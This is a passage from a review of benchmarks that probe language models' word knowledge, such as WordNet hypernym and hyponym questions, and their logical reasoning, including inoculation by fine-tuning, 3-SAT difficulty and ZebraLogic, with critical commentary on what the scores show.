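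Cao and colleagues used a stricter method, training classifiers only on direct links and then testing them on chains of two to nine links. They used three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and scores for all three fell as the chains got longer. Llama 3.1 8B did best overall but still scored below chance at nine links. The decline therefore also appears outside the multiple-choice format, though they measured what a classifier could recover, and a model's own answers might follow a different pattern.

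### Knowing a whole concept

If a model knows what trousers are, it should recognise them as a kind of garment, clothing and consumer goods, whichever wrong answers appear among the choices. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore grouped all the questions of one type about one concept into a semantic cluster. Cluster-level accuracy is the share of concepts for which a model answers every question in the cluster correctly.

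They calculated it on the development sets after a short retraining on the probes. The first two score columns are for RoBERTa.

| Questions | Average cluster size | Question-level accuracy (%) | Cluster-level accuracy (%) | Choices-only model, cluster-level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 10 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 14.7 |
| Synonyms | 6 | 81.2 | 61.7 | 18.5 |
| Hypernyms | 5 | 77.7 | 54.0 | 34.6 |
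| Hyponyms | 11 | 81.2 | 36.7 | 4.1 |

RoBERTa had the same question-level score on synonyms and hyponyms, but its cluster scores were 25 points apart. Richardson and Sabharwal take the hyponym result to mean that RoBERTa had only partial knowledge of a "vast majority" of concepts. This seems too strong, because RoBERTa failed on 63% of the concepts, and one wrong answer in a cluster of eleven was enough to fail.

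A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that RoBERTa's errors are concentrated on particular concepts. If it had an 81.2% chance of getting each hyponym question right, independently of the others, it would get all the questions in a cluster of 11 right with probability 0.812¹¹, or about 10%. The observed figure was 36.7%. For definitions, the same calculation gives 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, compared with the observed 75.0%.

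The cluster sizes are only averages, though, and the score expected from independent errors depends heavily on how the sizes vary. If half the hyponym clusters had 2 questions and half had 20, the average would still be 11, but independent errors would give a cluster score of about 34%. The hyponym result alone is therefore weak evidence that errors bunch within clusters. The definitions result is stronger evidence, since a similar split into clusters of 2 and 18 would give only about 46%.

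Some bunching of errors within a cluster would be unsurprising in any case, because a hyponym cluster contains on average only about two different right answers, each repeated with about five sets of distractors. A model that hasn't learned one of those answers may well get several questions wrong.

Faulty questions have the opposite effect. If the answer key were wrong for a random 2% of questions, about a fifth of 11-question clusters would contain at least one error, and a model that answered every question correctly would be marked as failing on those concepts. Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work.

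### Taxonomic knowledge in later models

Nobody appears to have published scores for current models on WordNetQA or DictionaryQA, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test similar knowledge, often with questions also drawn from WordNet.

The best current models have nearly solved the closest equivalent of the word-sense probe. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models choose the right WordNet sense of a word in a sentence, and the best scored 95.6%. Many of the remaining difficulties come from the test itself. After three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items, Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the hard items, the lexicographers agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). DictionaryQA probably has the same weakness, because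 it treats every dictionary entry as a separate sense even though entries can overlap (a bribe, for example, is also something given).

Even fairly small models now handle simple questions about categories fairly well. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, asked questions such as whether a cat is an animal, and gave credit only if the model also rejected four false categories, such as "vehicle". Most of their models, which had roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters, did well. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, used the same wording with two even smaller Qwen3 models. The model with 0.6 billion parameters had a macro F1 score (an average over the "yes" and "no" answers) of 78.5, and the one with 1.7 billion scored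 88.5. Always giving the more common answer would score 46.7. But the false categories in both studies were often quite unrelated to the object, so these tests are more like WordNetQA with random distractors.

In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), 12 models had to judge, among other things, whether three items all belonged to a WordNet category such as "animal" or "artifact". Most agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time. The strongest, GPT-5.2-Chat, agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.98).

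Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, used a measure close to cluster-level accuracy. They asked four-choice questions about every level of a taxonomy, with similar categories as distractors, and counted an item as correct only if the model got every level right. GPT-4o scored 96.9% on a biological taxonomy of animals and 98.8% on one of birds. On categories from WordNet, it scored 89.6% for animals but only 42.3% for artifacts. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored between 35% and 68% on the five taxonomies tested.

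GPT-4o is now an old model, and its low score on artifacts may partly reflect oddities in WordNet. When Qin and colleagues built their taxonomy from WordNet, they found "bubble" listed as a kind of ball and discarded categories such as "conveyance" as too abstract.

A model may not use the taxonomic knowledge it has. Qin and colleagues also gave models written descriptions of scenes and asked about the objects in them by more general names, such as "animal" for a dog. Models with additional training on images usually did better on this than the text-only models they were built from, although most pairs did about equally well on the direct questions. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images improved how the models used their knowledge but left the knowledge itself much the same.

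RoBERTa's lower zero-shot score on hyponyms than on hypernyms resembles a later finding. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, cite a 2024 study in which large language models predicted hypernyms more successfully than hyponyms. In their own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, however, a classifier recognised hyponym pairs more easily from the model's internal representations, with 84% accuracy at the best layer against 75% for hypernyms. But the hyponym signal was easier to disrupt than the hypernym signal by switching off a small number of internal features. They measured only the effect on the classifier, so it isn't clear whether this fragility causes wrong answers.

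More capable models can still be inconsistent about what counts as an example of a concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to give examples of concepts and later to judge the same examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to give one valid example and 0.60 when they had to give a list. For lists, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.42 (standard error 0.19). Accuracy on the benchmarks that supplied the concepts did not explain the differences. Most of the concepts came from fields such as medicine and finance, where judging an example can be much harder than deciding whether a poodle is a dog.

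## Short retraining, and what a high score afterwards shows

Before training on any hyponym questions, BERT got 27% of them right, compared with about 21% for guessing. After a short retraining on at most 3,000 such questions, it got 88% right. Richardson and Sabharwal used the retraining to distinguish missing knowledge from unfamiliarity with the question format, but how well it can do so is open to dispute.

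### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method and named it by analogy with vaccination. They gave a trained model a small dose of examples from a difficult new test, then measured it again on both the new test and its original task. They distinguished three outcomes:

- **The new score rises and the original score holds.** The original training data probably had a gap that the model could easily fill.
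- **Neither score changes much.** The model itself probably can't handle the new material.
- **The original score falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains artifacts that the other lacks.

They tried short retraining on tests that other researchers had made by altering MultiNLI pairs. One test added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. After retraining on 100 examples, the older NLI model ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered pairs, and it kept its accuracy on MultiNLI. Retraining on misspelled sentences hardly helped.

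On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after retraining on 100 examples, but it lost accuracy on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that so few examples had taught it arithmetic, and found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the test correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. A model can therefore score well after short retraining without learning the skill the test is meant to measure.

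### The lossless version

Richardson and colleagues wanted models to learn a fragment without losing their original skill. They called their variation lossless inoculation. For each number of examples k, from 50 to 3,000, they trained several variants of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). They then kept the variant M with the highest value of

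(S_new(M) + S_orig(M)) / 2

where S_new is its score on the new test and S_orig its score on the original task.

Here is an invented example. A model starts with 85% on its original task and 45% on a new one, and three variants train on the same 500 examples:

| Learning rate | New task (%) | Original task (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Medium | 94 | 84 | 89.0 |
| High | 99 | 62 | 80.5 |

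The high learning rate gives the best score on the new task, but the medium one gives the best average, with an inoculation cost of 85 − 84 = 1 point.

"Lossless" is an overstatement, since the formula allows a model to trade accuracy on the original task for accuracy on the new one. A variant with 99% on the new task and 80% on the original would beat the winner above, despite losing 5 points on the original task. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of maximising the new score while forbidding any large loss on the original task.

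### What the retraining achieved

On the logic and monotonicity fragments, BERT went from poor scores to nearly perfect ones:

| Model | Logic, before → after (%) | Monotonicity, before → after (%) | Points lost on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3 → 98.0 | 62.8 → 97.8 | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3 → 86.4 | 62.8 → 96.5 | 5.9 |
| Decomp-Attn | 42.1 → 71.7 | 48.4 → 93.5 | 6.7 |

The retraining often took only minutes, although finding the right settings took longer. Richardson and colleagues retrained the models on one fragment at a time, so these averages don't show that a single BERT model could master all eight fragments at once. The older models had particular trouble with comparatives, losing a lot of accuracy on their original task when retrained on that fragment.

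Richardson and Sabharwal used the same procedure on the WordNet and dictionary questions. The table gives accuracy on the test sets after retraining, with the points lost on science questions in brackets.

| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 84.1 (1.2) | 89.3 (1.3) | 42.4 (6.3) |
| Synonyms | 79.7 (0.4) | 81.3 (1.3) | 47.3 (6.8) |
| Hypernyms | 82.7 (0.5) | 87.7 (0.7) | 52.9 (5.7) |
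| Hyponyms | 88.0 (0.9) | 89.4 (1.6) | 61.1 (5.1) |
| Word senses | 79.1 (2.8) | 85.9 (2.2) | 55.3 (7.1) |

After retraining, RoBERTa scored between 2 and 10 points below the human estimates. Just 100 training examples raised its accuracy from 59% to 77% on two-hop hyponym questions with random distractors.

Mixing ordinary science questions into the retraining helped BERT and RoBERTa on the probes and reduced the drop in their science scores. It made ESIM worse on both the probes and the science questions. The smallest drops in the table may be partly noise, because Richardson and Sabharwal measured them on about 4,000 science questions, where a difference of half a point could easily arise by chance.

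### From fast learning to prior competence

When Richardson and Sabharwal infer that a model already had a skill because it learned a task quickly and with little training, they assume that the examples were too few to teach the skill itself, which is much more plausible for facts than for rules.

The hyponym questions test thousands of separate facts. A model can't learn which things are kinds of protest from an example showing that a crash landing is a kind of arrival. A hundred examples can't supply many of the facts in the test, so most of the knowledge behind RoBERTa's gain must have come from earlier training. Other models' lower scores support this. The best older network, trained directly on the probe, reached 64.2% on hyponyms, compared with RoBERTa's 89.4%. A model that saw only the answer choices reached 37.5%, so artifacts in the choices can't explain most of RoBERTa's score.

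The jump from 59% to 77% is good evidence that RoBERTa already had information about how words are related, but weaker evidence that it had the taxonomy. With random distractors, a model can often find the right answer by picking the choice closest in topic to the question, without any information about which concept is a kind of which. RoBERTa's high scores against closer distractors after 3,000 examples are better evidence that it had the taxonomy, although those scores still fell as the number of hops increased.

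A few examples may be enough to teach a logical rule. Models with no earlier NLI training mastered nearly all the fragments when trained on them alone, so BERT's score of 98.0% after retraining doesn't show that it could already do the logic. Richardson and colleagues are more careful about this and mostly write of teaching BERT a new fragment.

A small drop in performance on the original task shows that the retrained model can still do that task, but not that it had the new skill before retraining. A large network may have room to learn something entirely new without forgetting much. Richardson and Sabharwal themselves praise the capacity of these models to "absorb new phenomena at minimal cost", and that capacity would explain a high score without prior competence.

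### Learning the skill or learning the test set

A result in the first paper suggests that a model can do well on monotonicity without working out what each quantifier applies to. Decomp-Attn ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "every dog saw some cat" from "some dog saw every cat". Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives an entailment in the first case and a neutral pair in the second, but Decomp-Attn has to give both pairs the same label. It still averaged 93.5% on the two monotonicity fragments after retraining. Most of the test pairs must have been solvable without word order, so BERT's 97.8% is only weak evidence that it used sentence structure.

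Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model may improve through inoculation just by learning the regularities of one test set. They proposed checking for this by retraining the model on one kind of example and testing it on another. They turned sentences from MultiNLI into templates and had crowd workers fill in the gaps, which produced hundreds of premises from each template. This let them vary vocabulary, sentence complexity and the range of numbers separately.

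One set of examples concerned numbers. "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" entails that it lasted more than 2 years and contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5. BERT could learn such inferences but failed to apply them to different ranges of numbers. The other set concerned pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and BERT could handle complex sentences in the test only after training on a fairly wide variety of complex sentences. Rozen and colleagues point out that ordinary inoculation might not have revealed the failure with numbers.

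Richardson and colleagues took some precautions of this kind, using new names in the logic tests and new nouns and verbs in one monotonicity test. These checks rule out memorised words, but they leave the sentence patterns unchanged. Training on the simple monotonicity fragment and testing on the hard one would be closer to the test by Rozen and colleagues, but the paper reports no such result.

In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) varied the difficulty of the logic instead. Their task was satisfiability, deciding whether a set of sentences can all be true together. For example, "every poet is a baker", "no baker is a dentist" and "some poet is a dentist" can't all be true. The task also covers entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's denial can't all be true together.

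They generated sets of 15 to 30 sentences in five fragments of English and used a theorem prover to label each set. They used the length of the prover's proof that a set was contradictory as a rough measure of difficulty. They trained RoBERTa and two similar models on 60,000 examples per fragment. The table shows accuracy on contradictory sets only, averaged over the five fragments.

| Contradictory sets used in training | Proofs of up to 12 lines (%) | Proofs of 42 lines or more (%) |
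|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 93 | 68 |
| Hard (22 lines or more) | 59 | 92 |

The 25-point drop in the first row could just mean that long proofs are difficult. The second row is harder to explain this way, because a model that had learned a general method on hard problems should do even better on easy ones. In another experiment, RoBERTa was trained on chains of two to six links and scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten. It scored 54%, barely above chance, on random problems from the same fragment, although its training data had covered every type of contradiction that could occur in them.

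Schlegel and colleagues conclude that challenge sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a low score shows that a capability is missing, but a high score doesn't show that it is present. Their claim about high scores is well supported, but their claim about low scores is too strong. BERT's score on hyponyms rose from 27% zero-shot to 88% after short retraining, so a low zero-shot score can be misleading.

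Unlike inoculation, their experiments used tens of thousands of training examples, which gave the models far more opportunity to pick up quirks of the generator than 100 examples would. They also tested logical rules, so their results are weak evidence about whether RoBERTa already knew facts about words. A model is less likely to have merely adapted to the test if it was retrained on few examples, handles new vocabulary or keeps its original skill. Even all three together don't show that it can use its new skill on sentences from elsewhere.

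Both papers acknowledge this. Richardson and colleagues say it is an open question how far models trained on narrow fragments can generalise. Richardson and Sabharwal say readers should take their positive results "with a grain of salt", and recommend combining such tests with studies of what happens inside the models.

### Choosing problems that are hard

Richardson and Sabharwal next looked for an objective measure of difficulty. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2022), they borrowed one from computer science. They generated random logic problems of a standard type called 3-SAT, in which each rule links three items that may be true or false. They translated the rules into stilted English, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", which can be read as part of a recipe.

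The difficulty of such problems depends on the ratio

α = m / n

where m is the number of rules and n the number of items. If there are few rules per item, nearly every problem has a solution, and if there are many, almost none does. A model could then guess the answer from the length of the problem. Between these extremes is a narrow range where about half the problems have solutions, and Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from there. As a second measure, they counted the conflicts in a program called Z3, which are the points where it runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack.

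RuleTaker, an existing dataset that Richardson had helped to create, was very easy by this measure. It asks what follows from a list of facts and rules, and at least half of its problems caused Z3 no conflicts. After training on RuleTaker, RoBERTa scored 98.7% on the dataset's own test, but only 59.6% on harder problems in the same style, where guessing would give 50%.

Versions of T5, a language model from Google, scored 86.4% on hard problems with 5 to 10 items after training on hard problems, and 78.7% after training on a random selection. The versions trained on hard problems also did slightly better on easy ones, unlike the models that Schlegel and colleagues trained. But the two teams defined "hard" differently. Schlegel and colleagues removed contradictory sets with short proofs from the training data, whereas problems in the critical range can still include some with short proofs.

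The skill carried over only partly to larger problems. The best T5 model, trained on problems with 5 to 12 items, scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 items, 72.7% with 30, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50. Richardson and Sabharwal concluded that such models were still far from learning a reliable method of deduction.

In *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2024), Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro extended this work to five fragments of increasing theoretical complexity. The newest models they tested date from 2023. T5's accuracy fell from 88.3% on the simplest fragment to 70.1% on the most complex. But when it was trained on all five together, with 600,000 examples instead of 120,000, accuracy ranged only from 86.7% to 82.2%. Much of the apparent effect of complexity therefore depended on the training data. In a separate test, accuracy again fell on problems larger than those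 in training. GPT-4, which was not trained on the task, did better than chance but not well.

### ZebraLogic and current models

Current models can reason at length before answering, so researchers usually test them without retraining. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which Richardson and Sabharwal co-wrote, applied the same ideas about difficulty to 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, and the solver has to work out who lives where.

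One small puzzle has three houses. Eric drinks milk, and the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so Eric can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second house, so Eric must be in the third and the cook in the second. Arnold isn't in the first house, so he must be the cook, and Peter lives in the first.

With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements. The small puzzle has three attributes, which gives (3!)³ = 216, while the largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have more than 10¹⁷. To generate a puzzle, a program starts from a random solution, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as the solution remains unique. Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts, because a puzzle with many arrangements can still have an easy chain of clues.

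In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles in the best of three runs, including 97.2% of those with fewer than 1,000 arrangements and 42.5% of those with at least 10 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model without o1's training in long reasoning, solved 32.6% overall and none in the hardest group. Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent limits of the models.

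Those scores are now out of date. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the best result on the official leaderboard was 91.7%, from o3-mini. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page lists 97.3% for Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking, an open model from Alibaba. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* also reports 97.9% for a system that combines a small language model with a separate logic solver. That score reflects the system's ability to translate clues into formal rules more than a language model's own ability to search for a solution. On a harder set, ZebraExtreme, the same approach reached 84.75% with a different small model.

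*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested several long-reasoning models on 564 ZebraLogic puzzles and found that larger puzzles still led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy.

Many older logic tests no longer separate the best models. *HyperLogic* (2026) compared three of the best models on seven existing benchmarks and found that their scores differed by at most three points on five of the benchmarks. On its own harder questions, which are in Chinese, seven current models scored between 44.6% and 77.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were the most accurate, yet their reasoning was typically less than half as long as GLM-5.3's.
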